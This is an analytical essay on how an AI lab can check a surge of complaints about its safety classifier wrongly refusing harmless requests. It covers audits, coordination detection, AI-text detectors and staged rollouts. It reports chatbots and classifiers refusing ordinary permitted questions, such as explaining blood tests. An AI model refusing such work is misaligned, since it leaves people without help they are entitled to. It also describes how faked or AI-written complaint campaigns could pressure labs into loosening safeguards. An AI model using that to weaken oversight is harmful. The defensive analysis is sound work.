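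A fall in the number of blocks doesn't show that a safeguard has become more accurate. Suppose the 12,500 blocks include 10,000 harmless requests and 2,500 harmful ones, and the classifier misses another 100 harmful requests. The lab could then make either of two changes:

| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
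| Retrained classifier | 3,500 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Lower sensitivity | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

The lab could truthfully announce 52% fewer blocks after either change, and most complainants would be satisfied. Only the last column shows that lowering the sensitivity let through 1,000 more harmful requests.

Missed harms are hard to count because they are rare. Before the change, about one in 9,900 of the sessions that got through was harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful session about 90% of the time. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 0.3%, which still allows for nearly 3,000 missed harms. A lab can get a better estimate by checking more of the requests that the classifier nearly blocked, then correcting for oversampling them. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for finding rare failures. This would still miss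 harmful requests that the classifier scored as clearly safe, so the lab also needs to test the safeguard with known harmful requests and have testers try to get past it.

Anthropic's system card shows why both false refusals and missed harmful requests matter. Sonnet 5's classifiers blocked less defensive programming than Fable 5.1's, but they also failed to catch all the prohibited searches for vulnerabilities in compiled software. The instructions on Anthropic's website raised Fable 5.1's false refusal rate from 0% to 0.34%, but also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%.

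### When users were right and the tests were wrong

Even a lab with good tests may wrongly dismiss complaints that the tests don't support. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) confirmed the decline and attributed it to three separate faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler error that could remove the most likely next word from the model's options.

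The routing fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16% of requests to that model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

In a passage Willison quotes from *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic admitted that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between products, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's change.

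Replaying a complaint might not have reproduced the fault. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, 100 independent replays would have had only a 55% chance of reaching the wrong servers at least once. But a real user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users therefore had constant trouble while others had none, and the unlucky ones could easily have looked like exaggerators or bots.

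In a similar case in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in its programming tool. One introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems, partly because not all employees were using the public version. Anthropic said it found the faults thanks to users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

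These complaints were about quality rather than refusals, and a block usually leaves a clearer record than a poor answer. But a faulty update could also make a classifier block harmless requests for a small group of users, and a test on a correctly configured server would miss it. A complaint can also be true even if the user is wrong about the cause. Anthropic denied that it had reduced quality to cope with demand, but quality had dropped. After the 2025 faults, it decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

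### Requests that a lab can't see

Anthropic's privacy rules made the 2025 faults harder to find. The rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so staff couldn't always examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. Weakening those limits to catch people who fabricate complaints would reduce every user's privacy.

Some requests are missing from a lab's checks. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If the nursery worker had attached her lab report instead of pasting it, their replays would not have included her conversation. The people left out may also have different problems from everyone else.

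Retention limits can also make complaints harder to check. Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, so a complaint that arrives later may be impossible to match to a record. Where customers store the data themselves, they may also have to carry out any audit of blocked requests, and a customer who wants looser safeguards has an interest in the result.

A missing record is evidence against a complaint only if the lab would expect to find one if the complaint were true. If the account exists and its complete logs show no block at the stated time, the complaint is probably mistaken or false. If the lab deleted the logs or never had them, it should treat the complaint as unverified and ask for more information.

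A lab could check complaints later without keeping everyone's conversations. For each block, it could store the time, the classifier version and a digital fingerprint of the request, a short code calculated from the text. A user who later shared the request could then show that it was the one the system had blocked. This would work for the nursery worker only if she had kept her exact wording, and the fingerprint would not help the lab audit blocks that nobody reported.

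Outsiders have even less data for checking a lab's figures. Williams and colleagues tried predicting misbehaviour from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. That may be accurate enough to detect a large change in a model's behaviour, but the conversations can't show whether a particular person's complaint is true.

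## Testing whether complainants are real and independent

A match in the logs shows that a block happened, but ten matched complaints could come from one person with ten accounts, or from ten people paid by the same sponsor. A lab can look for signs that accounts are working together, examine how the complaints are written, or ask people to prove who they are. Each method sometimes casts suspicion on genuine complainants.

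### Signs of coordination

Accounts created within a few days of each other, or that share an internet address, a device or a payment card, may have a single operator. A lab can see these details for accounts on its own product but not for accounts on a forum. Anyone can see other signs, such as accounts posting at the same moments, telling nearly the same story or repeatedly promoting one another. OpenAI used several such signs to link the accounts behind the false story about leaked data.

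All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Hundreds of hospital staff may use a chatbot through one internet address, and a faulty update can bring a burst of complaints within an hour. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities also lead people to act alike without any plan to manipulate. Investigators therefore look for accounts that resemble each other more than these causes would explain.

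They often do this with a similarity network, in which each account is a point and a line joins accounts that behave alike. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) built such networks from 49 million tweets, using data from influence operations that Twitter had already identified in six countries. For shared links, the method works like this:

1. List the links that each account has posted.
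2. Give rare links more weight than popular ones, since two accounts are more likely to post a popular link by coincidence.
3. Score each pair of accounts from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links in the same proportions).
4. Remove the weaker connections, and treat the accounts that are still connected as suspicious.

Suppose one account has posted links A, B and C, and another has posted B, C and D. With equal weights, their similarity is 2/3. If everyone in the data has posted link C, its weight falls to zero and the similarity drops to 1/2.

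The threshold in the last step is a judgement call. Earlier researchers often kept only the top 0.5% of connections, but Luceri and colleagues found that this worked poorly and got better results by keeping the most central accounts in the network. They also combined five signals: shared links, reposts of the same tweets, identical sequences of hashtags, rapid reposting of the same accounts, and similar text. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from an operation scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The combined network scored 0.84, and a model trained on labelled examples scored 0.95. Similar text alone scored only 0.52, even with the best threshold.

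Combining signals can also link too many accounts. In the data used for *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), one or more signals linked at least 60% of all possible account pairs. The researchers discarded links that chance could explain, then counted how many signals still linked each pair.

A tight cluster of accounts is weak evidence of coordination. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined 26 known operations and compared the timing of each pair of accounts' activity with what independent users might produce. Their best result was a median F1 score of 0.62, where 1 means finding every member and accusing nobody else. Their method found unusually dense clusters almost everywhere. In ten cases where their theory predicted that the operation would be undetectable, the method found a dense cluster every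 time, and the cluster never matched the operation better than chance.

Larger groups are easier to detect. Iannucci and colleagues calculate a p-value for each pair, which is the probability that independent accounts would act so closely together by chance. They turn it into a score, −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. A practical test can detect a group of k accounts among n if the group's average score exceeds the smaller of

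√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

Among 800 complainants, ten coordinated accounts would need an average score of about 3.1 to be detectable, equivalent to a typical p-value of 0.016 for each pair. A hundred would need only 0.11, or a typical p-value of 0.33, which is close to the 0.37 expected of independent accounts. A lab can therefore detect a large campaign from resemblances too faint to notice in any one pair. These formulas are approximations for large groups, and they assume that the test has already allowed for innocent causes, such as a faulty update. Otherwise, the lab could mistake the users affected by the update for a campaign.

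### Campaigns run by AI

Varied AI personas weaken methods that look for suspicious similarity, as *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warned. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the effect in *TeleTwin* (2026). To real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, they added 5, 10 or 20 channels on which a language model promoted invented stories. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels took part.

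Methods that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting each worked only when a campaign had the feature they looked for, and otherwise did little better than guessing. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign in which each channel promoted the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The method did badly when each campaign channel told a vague story once a day in its own voice. On average, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included fewer than one from the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could catch 80% of the campaign's channels only by also flagging 16.6% of the real ones. They wrongly flagged 30% of channels that offered alternative views on geopolitics but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Channels that relayed the same sources were the most likely to look coordinated.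 Members of a patients' group who pass around the same example of a refusal could look coordinated for the same reason.

A complaint campaign could be even harder to detect, since each account needs to complain only once. The lab would then have only one message per account to compare, though it could also look at how the accounts had used its product.

The researchers also ran campaigns in a simulation where AI wrote even the ordinary channels' posts. Those posts were about 40 times more alike than real ones, and every method failed. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because all its channels used the same model, but real complaints may also grow more alike as more people draft them with chatbots.

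Some of the simulation's ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign. Something similar could happen to a real user who reads a forged complaint, recognises her own problem and writes in about it.

### What text detectors get wrong

Commercial AI detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI help. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested them on material that included short customer reviews, which are close in length to many complaints. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. But many complainants get some help from AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) checked how often detectors flagged 642 published abstracts after a language model had improved the prose.

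| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reviews wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
| Human-written 500-word passages wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages in a named author's style missed (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Human abstracts flagged after AI rewriting (Karr and colleagues) | 64–80% | 38–49% | Not tested |

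The figures for reviews are somewhat flattering, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold using the same texts on which they tested it.

The last row matters most for complaints. The detectors were arguably right that AI had worked on the abstracts, but people had supplied the substance. When Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through software that disguises machine prose, more than 96% escaped both detectors. So if the nursery worker asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint, a detector might be more likely to flag it than a carefully disguised forgery.

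A lab can't easily solve this by looking for partial use of AI. Hao (2026) writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that no generally applicable method reliably identifies text that mixes human and machine writing. Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

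AI-text detectors may be more likely to wrongly flag people who write in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Results now vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. When professional human editors polished the English, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%.

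Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English. A lab would need to test that claim on complaints, which are shorter and less formal than most of the writing in these studies. Detectors are known to do worse on short texts. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that an old OpenAI detector flagged shorter Reddit posts more often than longer ones. It also flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of other posts.

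Detectors can also miss short forgeries. When Dawkins and colleagues mixed real posts with ones from a version of GPT-4o they had trained on tweets, GPTZero classified only 49% correctly, no better than chance.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a test catches 95% of fake complaints and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and a lab applies it to 1,000 complaints. If 100 of them are fake, the test flags 95 fakes and 45 real complaints, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If only 10 are fake, it flags nine or ten fakes and about 50 real complaints, so about five out of six flags are wrong. The test's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer fakes to catch and about as many real complaints to flag by mistake. If 1% of complaints are fake, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one real complaint in 1,000 for nine in ten of its flags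 to be right.

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) reports that coordinated accounts usually make up a very small share of social media accounts, and it treats its results as a shortlist for people to inspect. But about four in five of the net neutrality comments were fake, and at that rate, 99% of the same test's flags would be right. A lab therefore needs some idea of how common fakes are before it can interpret a flag, though it may be running the test to find that out.

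It can get a rough idea from the number of flags:

share of fakes = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate).

If the test flags 140 of 1,000 complaints, the estimated share of fakes is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. The lab can use this to correct its count without deciding that any particular person is fake. But the estimate is unreliable when fakes are rare. If the true false positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, 1,000 genuine complaints would produce 60 flags, and the lab would infer that 11 were fake.

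Requiring two tests to agree can help a great deal. If a second test had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 90 of the 100 fakes would fail both tests, along with only two of the 900 real complaints. In practice, the mistakes often overlap. A genuine complainant who joined last week and adapted a template from a users' group might fail tests of both account age and similar wording.

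### Asking people to prove who they are

A lab can also seek evidence about the person behind a complaint. Every such check costs people some privacy and excludes some of them.

| Check | What it can show | Privacy cost | Who may fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Someone used the product before complaining | The lab examines past activity | New users, people who delete their history |
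| Payment | Someone paid for the account | A name becomes linked to conversations | Free users, people without a bank card |
| Contacting a sample of senders | The named person knows about the complaint | Relatives or colleagues may see the message | People who miss or distrust the message |
| Professional verification | The person has a particular job or qualification | An employer or licensing body may learn of the request | Patients, students, independent researchers |
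| Personhood credential | A person is behind the complaint and has not used the credential to complain before | Enrolment may require documents or a body scan | People who lack the documents or device, or refuse the scan |

Account history is the easiest evidence to check because the lab already has it. The number of sessions and their dates are often enough, so staff needn't read conversations. But an operator can prepare accounts months ahead or buy old ones, and a genuine newcomer whose first question is blocked has no history.

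Requiring payment makes false accounts more expensive. If a subscription costs $20 a month, 600 accounts cost $12,000 a month. That would deter a prankster but probably not a company or a government. A lab that counted only paying users would also ignore everyone on its free service, including many people with the least money.

Contacting senders works well for detecting stolen names, because the real person can say they never wrote, but it works poorly for detecting invented people, because whoever made up the complaint also controls the account and can reply from it. Silence proves little, as the South Coast air district's check showed, so the lab should treat people who don't answer as unverified, not fake.

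Verifying a complainant's profession is worthwhile when their request depends on it. If a complainant says that virologists need help with a restricted task, the lab has good reason to check whether they are a virologist. A nursery worker who wants to understand their own test results shouldn't need to show a licence, because anyone may want to do that.

Newer personhood credentials are designed to show that someone is a real person without revealing which person. *Personhood credentials* (2024) explains that a person enrols once with an issuer and can then use the credential with many services. Cryptography lets them prove that they hold a valid credential without showing it. They can also prove that they haven't yet used it with a particular service, or have used it fewer times than the service allows. A lab could accept one complaint per credential about each safeguard without learning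 the complainant's legal name.

The difficulty is making sure that nobody enrols twice. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes existing schemes that rely on iris scans, on tests that only humans are meant to pass, or on members who vouch for one another. Many people would reasonably refuse an iris scan if they only wanted to complain about a chatbot. Human-only tests get harder to design as AI improves, and vouching lets false members vouch for more false members, a weakness that Douceur identified.

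*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that any system for verifying that participants are real and distinct people should include everyone, treat them equally, and protect their security and privacy. It also warns about coercion. If someone pays or pressures people to use their credentials, the system will still count each of them as a separate, genuine person.

None of the checks in the table can rule that out. A lab could ask complainants whether anyone suggested, drafted or paid for their complaints. A dishonest sponsor would tell people to lie. But ordinary campaigners have no reason to hide a shared template, and their answers would explain much of the similarity that a network detects.

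### An excuse to ignore critics

A company that dislikes a complaint has a motive to decide that bots wrote it, and a scientific-sounding test could make that decision look respectable. The company could also adjust the test's thresholds until it classified embarrassing complaints as fake, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. Many people in the campaign to keep GPT-4o have already objected to being portrayed as fake.

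But companies can dismiss critics without any test. A manager could decide that complaints sound fake, much as Sam Altman did with the posts praising Codex. Critics could at least challenge a test with a published error rate.

How the lab uses a test largely determines whether it protects critics or silences them. The lab should set its thresholds before it knows which side they will favour, and apply the same test to praise and to demands for stricter safeguards. It can measure false positives by running the test on complaints it has already confirmed as genuine, with separate results for second-language writers and members of organised groups. Outside reviewers could examine a sample of the complaints the lab set aside, with private details removed. People should be able to contest a flag without giving more personal data than the original complaint required.

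The most useful protection is to limit what a flag can do. A flagged complaint might count for less in an estimate of how many people are affected, but the flag shouldn't stop staff from checking whether the safeguard is at fault.

### False names and real faults

Suppose an operator invents a nurse who complains that a chatbot won't explain a common blood test. The logs contain no such conversation, but when the lab's staff send the question several times in different wordings, the classifier blocks it. The operator has reported a real fault, perhaps unintentionally, and patients are probably running into it.

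The lab should fix that fault as it would any other, without accepting the rest of the story. A complaint from an invented nurse is not evidence that hospitals are suffering or that thousands of people have the same problem. If the complaint also demands that the lab switch off its biology classifier, the blocked question doesn't justify that, since retraining the classifier might be enough.

A surge of complaints might include 600 from invented people who all report the same block and 200 from real users. The 600 invented complaints still give staff only one fault to investigate. If staff can't reproduce it, they should investigate further before dismissing it, because some faults affect only certain users. Some of the real users may be able to supply the missing details, provided the lab hasn't discarded their complaints as part of the campaign.

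## A complaint surge worked through

This case is invented. A lab usually gets about 400 complaints a week from people who say its chatbot refused a harmless request. One week it gets 5,000. Staff match 2,000 of them to a logged block. Reviewers examine a random 400 of those and judge 240 to be false refusals, which is 60%, plus or minus 4.8 percentage points. About 1,200 of the 5,000 complaints would therefore count as substantiated.

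Reviewers also examine a random sample of 2,000 of the week's blocks, whether or not anyone complained about them. They judge 15% to be false refusals (plus or minus 1.6 points). In a sample of the same size from the week before, the share was 14%.

### Why the classifier probably hasn't changed

The share of wrong blocks rose by one point between the two samples, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 3.2. That range rules out an increase in wrong blocks close to the twelvefold jump in complaints. The samples give no sign that the classifier got worse, though they don't prove that it is unchanged.

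The lab also needs to check the total number of blocks, because a classifier that blocked twice as many requests could have the same error rate and still wrongly block twice as many. Suppose it blocked 100,000 requests in each week. False refusals then rose from about 14,000 to about 15,000. If the same share of complaints was sound in both weeks, about 96 of the 14,000 false refusals (0.7%) led to a substantiated complaint in the earlier week, compared with 1,200 of 15,000 (8%) in the week of the surge. Nearly all of the increase comes from people becoming more willing to complain. A news story, a users' group or a sponsor could have caused that, and the lab doesn't need to know which before it decides what to do about the classifier.

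The 60% figure is the most likely to mislead, because readers may take it for an overall error rate four times as high as the audit's. It covers only blocks that people complained about, and people complain more often when the block was wrong. In this example, 8% of false refusals led to a matched complaint, compared with about 1% of correct blocks.

That leaves 3,000 complaints with no match, which the lab should treat as unverified and follow up where it can.

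### What to fix

Suppose 70% of the substantiated complaints, about 840, concern lab results like the nursery worker's. The AI lab can use these complaints to locate the problem, but it should estimate the problem's size from the audit, which found 300 false refusals in its sample of 2,000. If 90 of those concerned lab results, the classifier wrongly blocks about 4,500 such questions a week. That is 30% of all false refusals, much less than the 70% share among complaints, but easily enough to justify a correction.

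The lab could rewrite the rules on lab results and retrain the classifier, or it could make the whole classifier less sensitive. Suppose retraining lets through 80% of the lab-result questions that the old version wrongly blocked, or 3,600 a week, along with 100 more requests that the lab wants to block. If lowering the sensitivity instead let through 30% of all wrongly blocked questions and 5% of the 85,000 correctly blocked requests, it would allow 4,500 more harmless questions. Only 1,350 of those would be about lab results, so most of the people who complained would still have the same problem, and 4,250 requests that the lab wants to block would get through.

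A narrow correction also limits what a forger can gain. If an operator had provoked all 840 blocks with harmless questions, the lab would only have started answering harmless questions about lab results, which real patients wanted anyway. Someone could still disguise a harmful request as a lab report, so the lab needs to test the new classifier on such requests.

Anthropic's August 2026 biology update was a similar correction, though the company did not say how much complaints had influenced its choice of topics.

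To justify loosening its safeguards in general, the lab would need evidence that false refusals hurt people more than it had assumed, or that missed harms do less damage. Five thousand complaints about one kind of question don't show either.

### If the audit gets worse and the accounts look fake

Now suppose reviewers judge 28% of the audited blocks to be wrong, double the previous week's share, and many of the complaining accounts are a few days old and behave alike. Dismissing the whole surge as an attack would overlook the increase in wrong blocks.

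Chance can't explain a rise that large, but the suspicious accounts might, if they provoked blocks on purpose. The lab should recalculate without them. The sample contains 560 false refusals. If 200 of these came from the suspicious accounts, and those accounts supplied no other blocks in the sample, 360 of the remaining 1,800 blocks are wrong, or 20%. If the same filter leaves the earlier week's figure at 14%, the rise is still 6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. In that case, the suspicious accounts inflated the problem, but the classifier also got worse for everyone else. If the filter removed some genuine users by mistake, the true figure is probably between 20% and 28%, which would still mean the classifier got worse.

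The lab should look for what changed that week. If it had updated the classifier, it could restore the old version within hours. But if the update closed a gap in the safeguards, as Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity classifier did in July 2026, the lab should keep the new classifier and retrain it.

The lab can deal with the fake accounts separately by suspending them under its ordinary rules and excluding their complaints from its estimate of how many people are affected.

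### If the people are real but the blocks are missing

In another version of the case, the audit results are the same and the lab confirms that all 5,000 complainants are different, real people, but only 150 of their complaints match a block. The lab has no reason to loosen the classifier, since the classifier doesn't seem to have caused these people's problems, but it shouldn't close the matter either.

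Drug regulators have received similar surges of complaints. New Zealand pharmacies switched to a new formulation of the thyroid medicine Eltroxin in 2007 and 2008. The active ingredient was the same, but the tablets looked and tasted different. Reports of side effects went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*. The article presents this as a nocebo response, in which people feel worse because they expect to. Publicity can add to the effect. When New Zealand's drug agency moved 45,000 patients to a different generic antidepressant, news outlets reported some patients' complaints about it. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* linked the television coverage to a rise in reports of adverse reactions.

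A larger surge followed a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox in France in 2017. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected that year. One team of reviewers found no pharmacological reason for them.

Complaints also surged in Israel when the makeup of Eltroxin changed there in 2011, but those patients reported mostly symptoms of hormonal imbalance. Doctors didn't know about the change, so they didn't connect it to the symptoms. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, an investigation then found that similar changes had led to hundreds of reports in Denmark and New Zealand, and that the manufacturer had not properly told the health ministry about them. The article treats the New Zealand reports as a warning that the ministry should have received, while *The Nocebo Effect* treats them as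 largely psychological. Both could be partly right. A regulator that saw only the number of reports could not have told the two explanations apart.

During the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the service it sells to developers and the system that runs its models were working normally. But the faults were in Claude Code and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each of the three changes responsible affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms.

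In the invented case, the lab should first check that its log includes refusals the model wrote itself and any hidden limits like those Anthropic placed on AI development in Fable 5. Staff should then list everything else that changed before the surge. They could also ask 200 randomly chosen complainants for permission to read the conversations they complained about. If 120 agree and the model itself had refused 84 of them, the lab has found the problem. Loosening the classifier would have weakened protection without helping any of those 84 people.

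If staff find nothing, the lab should leave the safeguard unchanged, tell people what it checked and invite specific examples. People may have made an honest mistake, such as misremembering an exchange or blaming the safeguard for an unrelated error.

### Let volume start the inquiry

In all three versions, the jump from 400 to 5,000 justifies an investigation but does little to show what the investigation will find. Drug monitoring has a formal procedure built on this distinction. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a "signal" as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an effect and is credible enough to be worth checking. After a signal is detected, someone verifies that the records contain enough evidence to justify more work. A regulator has 30 days to confirm that the signal needs further analysis.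 Confirmation does not mean that the medicine caused the effect, which is judged later, after a full assessment.

Several of the guideline's checks would suit a lab. Assessors remove duplicate reports and compare the number of cases with the number of patients who took the medicine, as the lab compared substantiated complaints with total false refusals. They also check whether a symptom stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine and returned when the patient resumed it. A lab can do something similar by replaying a request with the classifier off and then on. But removing duplicates doesn't catch a report about a patient who never existed.

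A drug regulator that fears a serious new side effect can restrict the medicine first and investigate afterwards, because acting on the complaints is the cautious choice. Acting on complaints about refusals means loosening safeguards, so a lab that does this before investigating takes the riskier course.

In 2019 Brian Sparks petitioned the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to recall Tesla's Model S, X and 3 cars. He argued that the number of complaints in NHTSA's database indicated "a severe and systemic malfunction" that made the cars accelerate on their own. Sparks had a short position in Tesla, so he stood to gain if the share price fell, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*.

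The agency investigated anyway. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), Sparks cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes. Investigators added 14 more crashes and examined recorded data from 118 of the 217 crashes. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes they reviewed, the accelerator pedal had gone down by at least 85%, and in 90% there had been no braking. They concluded that the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. About half of the crashes happened within six months of the driver starting to use the car, which fits that explanation.

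They also checked a complaint that seemed to rule it out, about a parked car that had moved with nobody inside. The logs showed that its motors were off, and the owner said the driveway was covered in fresh snow, so the car had most likely slid.

NHTSA judged the evidence separately from the person who submitted it. It had not accepted an earlier letter from Sparks as a valid petition because he hadn't given his name and address, but it included the incidents he listed in its analysis. A lab could treat an anonymous complaint the same way. NHTSA also said that its decision did not prevent it from acting on new information. It later reviewed and denied a petition that argued instead that the layout of Tesla's controls encourages drivers to press the wrong pedal.

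The review had weaknesses. It took a year, investigators had no crash data for 99 of the 217 crashes, and much of the data they did have came from Tesla. A lab that investigates complaints about its own classifier has a worse conflict of interest, because it is both the manufacturer and the investigator.

### Set the criteria before the surge

The figures in this invented case can support either loosening the safeguard or keeping it. A manager who wants to loosen it can point out that complaints rose twelvefold and that 60% of those checked were right, while one who wants to keep it can point out that 60% of all the complaints matched nothing and that the error rate barely moved. All of these statements are true, so a lab that chooses its test after seeing the figures can justify the decision it already preferred.

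The lab could instead decide in advance that a tripling of complaints starts an inquiry, that a rise of more than three points in the audit counts as possible evidence of a fault, and that a second sample must confirm the rise. The second sample matters because weekly audits will sometimes show a rise by chance, on average about once a year if each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The lab should also decide in advance who can approve a weaker safeguard. People who deal with angry customers or are responsible for sales targets can supply evidence, but someone else should make the decision.

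OpenAI has a published arrangement of this kind for its most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also set conditions for relaxing OpenAI's requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, disclose the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. A similar rule for pressure from complaints would be easy to write. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these conditions may change.

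No AI lab appears to have published a rule for handling a surge in complaints about refusals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, and commits the company to looking for the root cause and scope of any incident. That procedure is for cases where a model may have caused harm, so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that declines to explain a blood test.

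### Test for missed harms, then release in stages

Before the lab releases the retrained classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same known harmful requests, including some disguised as lab reports. It should decide beforehand how many additional misses it would accept. A general commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would support such a test. For chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep its protections "equally or more robust" over time, even if the details change. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes to the safeguards described in its risk reports do not significantly increase risk. The policy applies whatever the reason for the change, including a popular complaint.

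The lab could then give the new classifier to 5% of accounts for a week. If a full rollout would result in 3,600 newly answered questions a week, the trial would produce about 180, enough to confirm that the correction works. The trial would be much less useful for measuring danger. If a full rollout would let through 100 more harmful requests a week, the trial would let through about five, and staff might not notice any of them, so the lab has to run the tests before the trial.

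The lab should pick the trial accounts at random. If it started with people who had complained, an operator could get early access to a weaker safeguard by complaining from many accounts.

It should also keep the old classifier ready so that it can switch back quickly if something goes wrong. But restoring the old classifier won't take back dangerous instructions the chatbot has already given someone. The trial should therefore be smaller, and the tests stricter, when a single missed harm could be catastrophic.

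### Explain the decision

The lab could publish a short account of the case. It would report that complaints rose from 400 to 5,000, that a random audit found no clear change in the error rate, that requests involving lab results made up about 30% of false refusals, and that the retrained classifier did no worse than the old one on a stated number of harmful requests. Complainants would see that the lab had taken them seriously, and outsiders could question its reasoning.

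The law requires something similar for larger decisions. Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that the report published with a new model must include a way for users to contact the developer. Users can complain through that channel, but neither rule specifically requires a company to explain how complaints led it to adjust a classifier.

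Companies sometimes explain changes they made after feedback. Anthropic (2026) noted on its policy updates page that readers had found two passages of its scaling policy unclear, and explained how it had reworded them. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must also cover noteworthy changes to safeguards. Such a report might mention the correction in the invented case, but possibly months later.

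### What the checks cost

The delay harms people with a true complaint. If the correction takes eight weeks, roughly the time between Fable 5's launch and its biology update, the classifier will wrongly block another 36,000 questions about lab results. Falling back to a weaker model makes this less serious, since that model can probably explain a common blood test. The lab can also say early on that it is investigating, because staying silent until it is certain may lose it the users whose examples it needs. During the Claude Code faults, some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026).

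Reviewing the blocks also takes a lot of time. If two people each spend five minutes on every block, the two samples from the week of the surge take 400 hours, or ten people working full time for a week. Most of that time goes to the audit of 2,000 blocks, and the lab needs the same audit from the week before for comparison. In quiet weeks, it could audit 500 blocks, which would take about 83 hours. It would still notice if the error rate doubled, but it would probably miss a rise of two or three percentage points.

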